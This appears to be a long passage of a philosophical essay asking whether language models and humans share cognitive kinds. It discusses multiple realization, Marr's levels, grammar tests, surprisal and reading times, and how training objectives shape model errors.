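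If the answer does depend on the working, the model and the pupil share an algorithm by most people's standards. Both add decimal digits from right to left and write down the carry. They should also share some mistakes, such as dropping a carry, and both should be able to add numbers longer than any they have practised on, at least until they lose their place. The algorithm criterion would then classify ways of adding rather than the model as a whole, because the model would be in the pupil's kind when it writes out its working and in a different kind when it answers straight away.

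The model and the pupil may also match only in their written steps. The model may work out each small sum, such as 6 + 9, with lookup features, waves or a mixture of rules, while the pupil remembers the answer or counts on her fingers. On Pylyshyn's standard, the two are strongly equivalent only if these small sums are basic operations for both. For a pupil who counts, 6 + 9 is not basic, because counting takes several steps. If she remembers the answer, it is harder to say whether the sum is basic, because how she remembers it may be a question about her brain rather than her algorithm.

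## Does the physical implementation matter?

A pupil who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 relies on changes that practice has made in her brain, while a language model that gives the same answer relies on numbers in a computer's memory. Under the implementation criterion, that difference could put them in different cognitive kinds even if they matched in everything else. Most philosophers of mind reject this criterion, largely because of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1967.

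### The argument from multiple realization

Putnam argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state, as water is identical to H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives his argument in roughly this form.

1. Some mental kinds, such as pain, can occur in creatures whose physical states are of different types.
2. A kind that can occur in different types of physical state cannot be identical to any one of those types.
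3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical type.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is hard to deny. If pain were identical to the firing of a certain type of human nerve fibre, an octopus without those fibres could not be in pain. In support of the first premise, Putnam pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. Unrelated species also often evolve different physical mechanisms for the same ability. Since the brain-state theory covered every mental kind, one counterexample would refute it. Its supporters also held that the identities were laws of nature, so the theory had to hold for possible creatures as well as actual ones, which is why imaginary robots and Martians full of green slime appear so often in the debate.

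A brain-state theorist could answer that pain is the human state, or the octopus state, or the bird state, and so on. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that such a list would not be a kind in any physical science or appear in any of its laws. He accepted that each particular pain is a physical event, but denied that all pains are physical events of one type. Similarly, every payment is a physical event, but handing over coins and making a bank transfer have no interesting physical property in common.

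The first premise alone contradicts the implementation criterion. If a person and an octopus share a kind of pain but their physical states differ in type, sharing a kind does not require a physical match. A supporter of the criterion has to deny either that the mental kind is the same or that the physical difference matters.

### The replies of Kim and of Polger and Shapiro

Jaegwon Kim accepted that no single physical type corresponds to pain in general, but thought one might correspond to pain in each type of creature. Other philosophers compare pain to temperature, which in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but which a vacuum can also have despite containing no molecules. On this view, physical science can explain pain one type of creature at a time. This doesn't support the implementation criterion, because people and octopuses could still share pain as a gas and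 a vacuum share temperature.

Kim's other argument, from 1992, supports the criterion directly. He held that scientific kinds group things by what they can cause, and that a particular pain can cause exactly what the physical state realizing it can cause. If the physical states in a person and an octopus have different causal powers, the two pains belong to different scientific kinds. But no two human brains have exactly the same causal powers, so without some restriction, no two people would share a kind either. To avoid this, Kim needs to count only the causal powers that matter to the kind.

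Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a physical difference between two things of the same kind is either irrelevant, so the kind has only one realization, or relevant, so grouping the two together explains very little. He used corkscrews as his example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realizations of the corkscrew, because they share the properties that let them remove corks. Two devices that remove corks by quite different mechanisms do differ in a relevant way, but hardly anything else is true of both, and he called the generalizations that cover them "numbingly dull". Colin Klein has similarly pointed out that most discoveries about brittle steel do not apply to brittle glass.

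Ken Aizawa replies to Shapiro that relevant differences can compensate for one another. A lighter hammer swung faster can drive a nail as far as a heavier one, even though weight and speed both affect how far the nail goes.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Shapiro and Thomas Polger set a test of relevance for multiple realization. Two systems must perform the same function in different ways, and those differences must contribute to their performing the same function. Their best-known negative case is an experiment on developing ferrets, in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The animals could see, but much less well than ordinary ferrets, so the difference in wiring explains a difference in vision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that sceptics also point out that the rerouted region developed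 some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, so the physical difference was smaller than it first seemed.

The test is difficult to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects were a genuine case of multiple realization, but accepted in 2016 that they were. They still think that genuine cases are rare for mental kinds. Rarity is a good reason to doubt that most mental kinds occur in many materials, but the implementation criterion applies to every cognitive kind, so a single genuine case would refute it. They also say that imaginary cases need evidence, and that the best evidence that a kind could occur in other materials would be that many kinds already do.

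A person and the 2023 network that adds modulo 113 do fairly well on this test, because they get the same right answers by different methods. But they differ more in algorithm than in material, and a computer could run either method. If the two share a kind, Shapiro would also find most of what they have in common uninteresting.

### Deep learning in the debate

Until recently, animals were the only actual cases anyone could examine for multiple realization. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that trained networks are the most plausible man-made realizations of human capacities so far, and mention networks that recognize speech, process language and track moving objects. They use these networks against William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who argued in 1999 that multiple realization looks common only because philosophers describe mental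 states coarsely and brain states finely. Bechtel and Mundale pointed out that brain scientists identify brain areas partly by what the areas do, so people and monkeys can have the same area despite many physical differences.

McGrath and Russin reply that this approach cannot be extended to artificial networks. Extending it would mean that any system that did the job of the prefrontal cortex had a prefrontal cortex, whatever its material. "Brain area" would then name a function, and the same function can be implemented in many materials, as Putnam and Fodor said. The same problem would affect any version of the implementation criterion loose enough to let a computer chip match a brain.

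McGrath and Russin are mainly concerned with a different inference, that because mental kinds can occur in many materials, psychologists can ignore the material. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on it in 1988 when they argued that neural networks at best implement the symbol-manipulating programs that psychologists should be studying. McGrath and Russin draw a comparison with chess, which people can play with coconuts in the sand. Being a pawn doesn't depend on size or shape, but an observer who didn't know the rules could guess from the matching size and shape of the front row that those pieces all move the same way. Physical details can therefore be evidence about a kind without being part of what makes something a member.

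McGrath and Russin concede that nobody has conclusively shown a particular network to realize a human capacity. More data on the network's performance may not be enough. Counting a speech-recognition network as a second realization of human speech recognition already assumes that the two share a capacity, and under the implementation criterion they do not.

### What is the implementation of a trained network?

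Applying the implementation criterion to a network requires deciding which part of it is the implementation. Ku and colleagues place a language model's units and weights at this level, as the counterparts of nerve cells and their connections. An engineer might instead call the chip the implementation. Between the two is the program's arithmetic, including the order in which it adds numbers and how many digits it keeps.

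If someone copied the 2023 network's weights from a graphics chip to a laptop's main processor, the circuits would be different, and the laptop might add the same numbers in a different order. The order can slightly change the result because computers round. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Such differences would not change the network's answers to addition problems, because at its recorded loss the wrong answers together get only about one part in four million of the probability. In a language model, two possible next words can be nearly tied, so rounding could occasionally change a word and everything the model writes after it.

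Now suppose the chip and program stay the same, but two networks with the same design start training from different random weights and end up using different frequencies. The candidates for the implementation give different results in the two cases.

| Candidate | One set of weights on two chips | Two random starts on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Different |
| The program's arithmetic | Same except for rounding | Same |
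| Chip | Different | Same |
| The network's fixed design | Same | Same |

Requiring a strict physical match is too strict a test if the weights are the implementation, since no two people have the same connections between their nerve cells. If the chip is the implementation, a network changes kind when someone copies it to a new computer. But everything Nanda and colleagues discovered about their network's frequencies, and about the effect of removing one, would be true of the copy.

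A person could replace the chip by doing the network's arithmetic on paper. One sum would take her more than 100,000 multiplications, or over 270 hours at ten seconds each. Leaving out a key frequency would spoil her answers just as it spoils the machine's. She is physically like any other person doing sums, but findings about mental arithmetic would not predict which of her final answers were wrong.

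Whether a chip runs the network depends on more than how people label its states. Ma and Kanai (2026) use a transistor to explain why in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. People choose to call a high voltage "1", but the device determines whether that voltage opens the next gate. On their account, a system implements a computation only if changes to its states would affect later states in the way the computation requires. Both chips meet this condition, because changing a stored weight on either one would change the later steps in the same way.

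In an ordinary program, the programmer writes down the algorithm and can then choose a machine to run it. A neural network's program has much the same steps whatever the network has learned, and the difference between a network that adds and one that subtracts is in the weights. The weights are therefore part of the procedure for someone studying the chip, but for someone studying the waves they are the parts that carry it out. This is one way to understand Ku and colleagues' remark that neural networks "blur the line" between Marr's second and third levels. Implementation is relative here, since the weights implement the wave algorithm, the program implements the operations on the weights, and the chip implements the program.

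Some of the confusion arises because Marr's scheme leaves out what Pylyshyn called functional architecture. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, puts a level of "computational architecture" between the algorithm and the hardware. In an ordinary computer, the architecture is the arrangement of processor and memory, and the hardware is the microchips that realize it. An algorithm can run only on an architecture suited to it, and the hardware limits which architectures are possible. Marr and Poggio's 1976 framework had such a level, called "mechanisms", but Marr left it out of *Vision*. Poggio told Piccinini that this was partly to keep the scheme simple.

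A network's fixed design (its layers, attention heads and type of unit) is the natural counterpart of functional architecture. But the line between architecture and what the network learns is not clear, because training can add what look like new basic operations, such as the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines a 6 with a 9. A language model's weights also stay fixed while it answers a question, as functional architecture should, but they store facts, which Pylyshyn would have counted as knowledge rather than architecture.

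### The case for a physical requirement

A computer's algorithm is easy to separate from its material because engineers design chips that way. Any voltage within a certain range counts as 1, and small variations in voltage or temperature don't change the result. Nobody designed the brain to have this separation. Piccinini describes neural tissue as alive and surrounded by blood, hormones and other signalling chemicals, and he argues that neural computation is not digital. He therefore thinks evidence about the brain's hardware is essential for finding out which algorithms people use.

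Tiredness may be a process that depends on its physical medium. As brain cells use energy, a by-product called adenosine builds up and dampens their activity, and coffee keeps people awake by blocking its effect. The brain's energy use therefore changes how it processes information. A description of only the brain's representations and processing steps would leave out one reason why attention fades in the evening.

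Lasting memory is another candidate for a physical kind. The philosopher John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered one protein in the chain, the animals had normal short-term memory but could not form lasting memories. If this chain is part of what lasting memory is, no computer has it. Aizawa replied that the proteins vary between species, so whether flies and mice count as physically alike again depends on how finely we describe them.

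A programmer could add a quantity to a model that rises with use and weakens its attention, as adenosine does in the brain. Defenders of a physical requirement would say that this only simulates tiredness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses a similar argument by John Searle, who observed that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator really adds. Whether a simulation has the capacity it simulates therefore depends on whether that capacity is more like adding or like a hurricane. Being tired may be more like a hurricane, and remembering is harder to place.

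Even if a human capacity can't be separated from its material, it doesn't follow that every member of the kind needs that material. Any explanation of how a pigeon flies must include feathers, but bats fly without them. Anyone who requires a physical match also has to show that systems without the material lack the capacity itself, not just the human version of it.

### Consciousness and cognition

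Much of the case for a physical requirement concerns consciousness, meaning whether it feels like anything to be a system. Ma and Kanai summarize the views of Searle, who ties consciousness to the biological causal powers of the brain, and of others who tie it to metabolism and to how living things maintain themselves. These reasons do not automatically apply to cognition, since a network could add correctly without feeling anything. Even if pain turned out to need living cells, that would be no reason to think arithmetic does. The success of adding machines also doesn't show that a machine could feel pain. Putnam's argument is harder to assess because its main example, pain, is a feeling.

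*From cacophony to hierarchy* is also about consciousness, but its division of Marr's third level into causal structure, functions in an organism and interactions with the environment is useful for cognition as well. The paper includes a level only if some serious theory locates consciousness there and coarser levels cannot express what that theory needs. It treats a requirement for a special material, such as carbon, as a limit on what can realize these levels, not as a separate level.

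Hunger, another of Putnam's examples, shows why the division matters. People and octopuses have very different nervous systems, but both have bodies that need food, and hunger helps them get it. If they share hunger, then hunger doesn't require a particular neural structure, but it might still require a body that needs food. An artificial neural network has no such body, whichever chip it runs on. Adding seems to require neither a particular neural structure nor a body that needs food, since a cash register can add.

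*From cacophony to hierarchy* also repeats a warning from Polger and Shapiro that a kind found in several materials may still be impossible in others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Both structures are made of nerve cells, so the example is weak evidence that memory can occur in silicon.

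### Is a physical match necessary?

The strongest evidence against requiring the same physical implementation for every cognitive kind is the network copied from one chip to another. The copies differ only in matters such as speed and power consumption. So if a cognitive kind is a grouping in which findings carry over, any kind based on findings about errors, damage and learning can include both copies. This doesn't apply to a kind whose findings depend on the material, as findings about coffee do. Because the example compares two copies of one network, not a person and a machine, it shows only that implementations don't always have to match.

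The first premise of Putnam's argument depends on the judgment that a person and an octopus have the same kind of pain, which Kim and Shapiro give reasons to question. The examples from deep learning depend on a similar judgment about people and networks, so they leave the question open, as do the arguments on the other side. Polger and Shapiro's argument that clear cases of multiple realization are rare does not show that there are none. Some brain processes cannot be separated, but this may be true only of the human version of a capacity.

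A better test would change only the material a person's memory depends on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that people might one day remember with the help of implanted silicon chips. Suppose a chip replaced a patient's hippocampus, and she still remembered events, forgot them at the usual rate and confused similar ones as before. For researchers who study forgetting, at least, her memory would be good evidence that this cognitive kind does not require matching tissue. Researchers who study how sleep or drugs affect memory might find that little of what they knew still applied to her.

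## Language: a capacity whose computation is itself disputed

A person, a network and a lookup table may add 87 and 64 modulo 113 in different ways, but nobody doubts that the right answer is 38. For language, linguists, psychologists and engineers disagree about which function a speaker computes. Drayson expected this problem with capacities that draw on everything a person knows. Nobody can use the computation criterion to decide whether a language model shares the human capacity for language without first choosing a description of the function speakers compute. Three descriptions are in common use, and each leads to a different answer.

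### Three accounts of what language computes

One account of the computation is that language users predict the next word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and training raises the probability of whatever came next. Ku and colleagues treat this objective as the model's computational level. People predict words too. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that readers find unlikely words harder to process and that speakers pause before them. If prediction is all there is to language, models have the human capacity and are probably better at it than people.

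Speakers know things that raw probabilities don't capture. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about one in 2^49. It gives the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about one in 2^55, which is 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. Speakers also seldom aim for the most likely words. Someone telling a stranger the time looks at a clock rather than giving the time that people mention most often.

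Generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky, describe a language as a mental system that pairs forms with meanings. "Old men and women" has two meanings because speakers can group its words in two ways, and a theory of English should give both groupings and no others. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Johan Bolhuis and three colleagues argue that language models are useless for linguistics because they analyse strings of words without forming any structures that determine meaning.

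Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings, just as children who learn from sounds learn more than sounds. Some of the evidence comes from sentences that differ by one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that tracks the subject should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. GPT-2 preferred the right verb every time for plural subjects and 79% of the time for singular ones, while people scored 85% on this kind of task. Ahuja and colleagues trained models on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, and the models still matched verbs with distant subjects instead of the nearest noun.

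These tests cover form but don't establish which meanings a model pairs with the forms. Most of them are also in English. Bjarki Ármannsson and three colleagues tested a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best language model, from 2024, was 57% accurate, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Icelandic children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest online collection of Icelandic text has about 2.6 billion. So a model can match people's grammar closely in one language and poorly in another, even when it has far more text to learn from than a child does.

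Bolhuis and colleagues also claim that models, unlike human brains, cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones, such as a language whose rules depend on counting words. In a 2024 study, Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on English and on unnaturally altered versions of it. The models learned every altered version more slowly than English. Futrell and Mahowald add that in one experiment people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because the two versions affected people's brains differently. These results make it harder to separate people from models by what they can learn.

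A third account is that people use language to act on one another, for example by warning, promising or asking. Someone who says "There's a wasp on your collar" wants the listener to do something about it. Several commentators on Futrell and Mahowald's article object that language models don't use language this way, and Futrell and Mahowald largely agree about models trained only on text. They expect the gap to narrow as developers train models on people's feedback and use them as agents. An agent that asks a user which file to change, because it can't finish the job otherwise, uses the question for roughly the same purpose a person would.

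| What language computes | Model trained only to predict text | Model trained further on feedback and used as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | Match, though different words may surprise it | Looser match, since feedback rewards useful answers over likely ones |
| Pairs of forms and meanings | Disputed; good on much English grammar, poor on the Icelandic pattern | Disputed for the same reasons |
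| Effects on other people | No match | Possible match, if its goals count as goals |

### Are language models model systems?

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models can serve as "model systems" for studying human language. They compare language models and people to aeroplanes and birds, whose wings are very different but must obey the same aerodynamics. In their view, models and people share the function of encoding and decoding strings of words bit by bit while predicting what comes next. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2026 with commentaries and their reply.

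Futrell and Mahowald also expect some overlap in mechanism. Networks trained to recognize objects developed edge detectors and later stages that resemble parts of the primate visual system. Language, like vision, is a hard problem with many constraints, so it should have few solutions according to the contravariance principle, which Sripada also uses.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, rejects the claim that language models are models of human language at each of Marr's levels. He defines a model as something that makes correct predictions and has parts that correspond to parts of what it models. He thinks language models clearly fail at the implementation level, because the researchers who developed modern neural networks deliberately stopped imitating biology.

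At the algorithmic level, Resnik doubts that similar problems lead to similar mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins both have to find prey, for example, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. He also thinks that language, unlike object recognition, divides into very distinct subproblems. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets have lungs like ours. Enthusiasts for language models instead infer similar workings from similar performance.

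At the computational level, Resnik objects that evolution works by modifying what already exists, so one elegant function is unlikely to cover everything people do with language. Even if one did, researchers would still have to connect it to processes spread across many specialized parts of the brain. He considers language models valuable as tools, for example to estimate how likely a word is, but thinks that calling them models of cognition adds to the hype.

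Resnik imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He asks why anyone would expect those brains to use human mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would learn a great deal from studying the aliens even if the mechanisms differed, just as dolphin researchers would learn from a group of sharks that were easy to examine.

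That is a good reason to study the aliens, but a weaker claim than the original. Sharks would be useful to dolphin researchers partly as a contrast, whereas a model in Resnik's sense is useful because its parts correspond to the parts of what it models. Futrell and Mahowald's better reply is that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together, which makes language more like a single hard problem than Resnik allows. They accept that this makes shared mechanisms possible but doesn't prove that such mechanisms exist.

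### What reading times reveal

Reading times allow a more precise comparison. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. According to surprisal theory, the extra time a reader needs for a word is proportional to its surprisal, whatever makes the word unexpected. On ordinary texts, surprisal estimates from language models correlate reliably with reading times, and researchers have found this correlation in several languages.

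Sentences that mislead the reader, which psychologists call garden-path sentences, are a harder test. In "The boy handed the parcel smiled", most readers take "handed" as the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "smiled". "The boy who was handed the parcel smiled" means the same but doesn't mislead. Psychologists compare reading times for the two versions at the word that reveals the mistake.

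*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that for one type of garden-path sentence, GPT-2's surprisal at the critical point is about 4 bits higher than in the clear version, which correctly predicts that people slow down there. But reading times rise by only about 2 milliseconds per bit, so the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds, while people often slow down by tens of milliseconds or more. To predict a 50-millisecond slowdown, surprisal would have to be 25 bits higher, which would make the critical word about 34 million times less likely than in the clear version. None of the language models in the study had surprisal values that could account for the human effect.

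*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) describes an attempt to separate how unexpected a word's grammatical role is from how unexpected the word itself is. Including the grammatical part usually increased the predicted slowdown, but the prediction was still far smaller than the slowdown in human readers.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...* (2022) reports that surprisal from larger models matches human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. Larger models have apparently memorized so much text that names, for instance, are more predictable to them than to people. This counts against the idea that more capable models will be more like people.

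One possible explanation for the garden-path results is that a model keeps many readings of a sentence open, while a person settles on one or two and has to start again if those fail. If so, people slow down partly because they are starting again. That extra time depends on the reader's algorithm, so better estimates of how likely the word is would never account for it.

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, see surprisal theory repeating a pattern from the history of psychology. In the 1960s, researchers tried to explain how hard a sentence is to process by counting the grammatical operations needed to derive it, but too many cases didn't fit. Surprisal theory also relates one general measure of complexity to one general measure of difficulty, and its exceptions are accumulating. Nair and Phillips list linguistic illusions and sentences that reverse who did what to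 whom. A standard example of a linguistic illusion is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine at first but has no clear meaning.

Nair and Phillips mainly argue that matching how hard people find each word doesn't explain what people do with it. In a language model, every effect of predictability comes from its probabilities. A person may also read a word faster because earlier words have brought related meanings to mind, and a model's probabilities mix such associations with real expectations. Nair and Phillips would use these probabilities as one part of theories of the steps people take to process language. They also favour predictive coding, in which a network predicts its own input and processes the errors. A model of this type, which Nair and Resnik helped to develop, predicts reading data about as well as language models of similar size.

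Futrell and Mahowald accept much of this. They had already written that people seem to predict under tighter memory limits than language models do, and they cite attempts to build such limits into models. Those attempts may well produce better theories of reading. But if a model matches people only after researchers restrict its memory, the match is evidence about the restricted model, not the one people chat with.

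### A good model and the same capacity

Being a good model of human language is different from having the same kind of capacity that humans have. A table of how often words follow one another can predict some differences in reading time, but nobody thinks it knows English. A fluent signer has the human capacity for language but would be a poor model of how people recognize speech sounds.

Resnik denies that language models are good models of human language and doubts that they share our mechanisms, but he doesn't deny that they converse well. Nair and Phillips also focus on explaining human processing and take no position on whether a machine could have the capacity for language. Bolhuis and colleagues deny both that language models are good models of human language and that they have the capacity.

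Futrell and Mahowald claim both that language models are useful model systems and that large models "really do learn language", though perhaps not in the way people do. If the computation in language is pairing forms with meanings, the second claim amounts to saying that models and people match at the computational level, while leaving open whether they use the same algorithm.

Their account of grammar offers some support for a shared kind. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that counts as real because it makes prediction much simpler, even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. "Grammatical subject" is such a description if it predicts the verb choices of both people and models. A finding about subjects in one could then carry over to the other, as findings about members of a kind should. The garden-path results suggest that findings about which sentences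 people or models accept carry over better than findings about where they have difficulty.

### Symbols as the problem, networks as the mechanism

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose dividing the explanatory work between Marr's levels. They start from a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", which is easy to explain if thinking consists of combining symbols by rules. The neural networks of the time did not guarantee this ability.

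Large language models now mostly pass this kind of test, and about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 writes have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence that people think in symbols. They suggest that grammars and logic belong at the computational level, where they describe the abstract problems that people and networks solve. They think neural networks provide an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate the solutions.

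If they are right, people and language models share a kind under the computation criterion to the extent that both approximate the same grammar. But two systems can be close to the same ideal and depart from it in different ways. People get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which English grammar allows. Language models can respond unsafely to a dangerous request because someone changed its spelling or capitalization. We can say that both compute the same function only if we set these departures aside as errors, and the computation criterion provides no rule for which ones to set aside.

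People and language models share some reasoning errors, such as being more likely to accept an argument as logically valid if they already believe its conclusion. Marr advised looking at how methods fail, and by that standard this shared error is better evidence of similarity than correct answers would be.

The proposal doesn't yet satisfy the algorithm criterion. "Neural network" is too broad to count as an algorithm, since the 2023 network and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both transformers but add by different methods. The evidence also removes an argument for symbols in the human mind, but it doesn't prove that there are none. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks might work by implementing symbols, and they say they aren't claiming that AI systems match human cognition. They also note that people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train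 on trillions and are much less impressive when trained on only as many words as a person gets. Under the implementation criterion, people and models would still belong to different kinds.

Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy helped develop this proposal and also co-wrote the paper by Ku and colleagues, which describes a language model's computational level as next-word prediction. The two descriptions are compatible as long as predicting text well requires following its grammar, but they conflict when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.

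### When the right answer is unlikely

McCoy and colleagues looked for such cases in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. Besides GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters, they found that it decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues present these results as evidence that some patterns in a model's behaviour still reflect its training objective.

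Bayes' rule explains why. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to how well the answer fits the question, multiplied by how common the answer is in general. If only one answer fits, its frequency makes no difference. But if a model counts imperfectly, a list of 29 letters might fit "29" only twice as well as "30". If "30" is also ten times as common in text, the model should favour "30" by five to one.

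Counting letters and predicting text are therefore different functions, even though they often have the same output. Nothing about counting makes 30 an easier answer than 29. If GPT-4's answers depend on how often people write each number, it is not computing the same function as a person who counts, so under the computation criterion the two don't share a capacity for counting. The cipher is weaker evidence, because people use probability there too. Someone who decodes "the cat sat on the mct" will correct the last word, but can't correct errors that way in a random string of words.

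Training a language model to predict the next word does not show that it is only a next-word predictor. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the training objective describes the pressure that shaped a model but not the system that resulted, much as "gravity acting on water" doesn't describe the shape of a river. On his view, the algorithm determines what kind of system it is. McCoy's results are compatible with this, since the objective predicted where GPT-4 would make mistakes but doesn't specify the mechanism that produces them. Developers also train models on more than prediction, and GPT-4 was further trained on people's feedback.

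Reasoning models are a useful test because developers also train them to reach correct answers, which brings their training objective closer to the task. In 2024, McCoy and his colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely, and it generally wrote more reasoning before answering when the task or the answer was improbable.

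Developers have released much stronger reasoning models since then, and some may get all of these questions right. Perfect scores wouldn't prove that the effect had gone, because a model could still need more reasoning to reach an unlikely answer. A person takes slightly less time to count 29 letters than 30, because the list is shorter. If a model regularly needed more reasoning for 29 than for 30, that would suggest its effort still depended on how often people write the number.

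## Kinds defined by several levels, or by the investigator's purpose

Findings about which sentences people accept generalize to language models better than findings about where readers slow down, but Marr's levels don't determine which findings matter more. Some philosophers deny that any single level settles whether two systems share a kind. They either require members of a kind to resemble one another at several levels, or let the relevant level depend on the investigator's purpose.

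### Kinds that span levels

Smortchkova and Murez, in *Representational Kinds*, contrast people's mental representations of wombats with their representations of actions. Both groups are easy to define by what they represent, but psychologists have learned things about representations of actions that don't follow from the definition. When a hand appears to move across a body, people see it take a longer path that a real arm could follow instead of a shorter, impossible one. Working memory has a limit for actions separate from its limits for colours and shapes. Representing an action also seems to use some of the same brain mechanisms as performing one. By contrast, what psychologists have found about representations of wombats applies equally to representations of kangaroos.

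From such cases, Smortchkova and Murez argue that kinds of mental representation are "multi-level".

1. Scientists use kinds to make predictions and to explain what they observe.
2. Cognitive scientists explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler parts, and they do so at several levels.
3. So a kind of mental representation must have shared properties at more than one level, or it could not play its part in these explanations.

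The conclusion may not follow, because an explanation can cover several levels even if each kind in it belongs to only one. To explain how a cash register adds, an engineer can use the concept of addition, which also applies to lookup tables, and the concept of a transistor, which also applies to radios. Smortchkova and Murez reply that apparent single-level kinds either are not kinds in cognitive science or have further properties at other levels. But they also let researchers divide Marr's levels more finely, and with enough levels almost any kind would span two.

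Smortchkova and Murez don't require a match at every level. They accept multiple realization, and they note that neuroscientists sometimes identify representations of faces by what they respond to and where in the brain they occur, without knowing the algorithm. Their account covers only representations, but they describe how Kourken Michaelian applies the same approach to whole memory systems by asking whether the systems share a task, a procedure and an implementation.

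Their AI example is a machine that recognizes actions by looking them up in a huge store of past examples. They think cognitive scientists would not put its capacity in the same kind as ours, because the computations are too different. In a note, they add that the two would share a kind if the brain turned out to use something like a lookup table. A discovery about the brain could therefore change how we classify the machine without any change in the machine.

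### Parts that recur in explanations

Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, starts from the parts that scientists use to explain what creatures can do. One of his examples is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly lit receptor in the eye reduces the signals from its neighbours. Suppose each receptor's response is the light it receives minus a fifth of the total light on its two neighbours, and the light along a row falls from 10 to 2 in steps of 2. Receptors well inside the bright stretch respond at 6, but the last one before the slope responds at 6.4 because one of its neighbours is dimmer. Receptors well inside the dark stretch respond at 1.2, but the first one after the slope responds at 0.8 because one of its neighbours is brighter. These differences sharpen the edge. They may also explain Mach bands, the light and dark stripes that people see at the ends of such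 a slope, although Weiskopf notes that this explanation is disputed.

Horseshoe crabs, cats and people all see Mach bands and have lateral inhibition in their eyes, but the wiring is quite different. In the crab, the fibres form an almost random tangle and signal with histamine. Mammals have orderly layers of cells and signal with GABA instead. Engineers have built silicon retinas that have lateral inhibition but no signalling chemicals. Findings about contrast apply across these systems, but findings about drugs that block the chemicals don't apply to the silicon retinas.

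Weiskopf counts a functional grouping as a kind if it plays a part in well-supported models of how creatures do things. Its "kind score" rises with the importance of that part and with how widely the models apply. Lateral inhibition, for example, helps to explain vision, touch and hearing, which answers Shapiro's objection that groupings of physically different things explain very little. The periodic code in the 2023 network is also a plausible candidate for a kind, particularly if grid cells use a periodic code.

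Weiskopf also counts short-term memory buffers as a kind that people share with digital computers. But he doubts that many generalizations hold for all such buffers, so studying a laptop's buffer wouldn't show how many words a person can keep in mind. In his sense, two systems share a kind when the same type of part belongs in explanations of both, even if findings about one don't hold for the other. Researchers who compare people with AI usually want findings that do hold for both.

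### How much must an AI system share?

On both accounts, being a kind is a matter of degree. Smortchkova and Murez describe an ideal "maximal" kind, whose members share properties at every level, and actual groupings come more or less close to it. Weiskopf says there is no general answer to how high a score has to be for a grouping to count as a kind.

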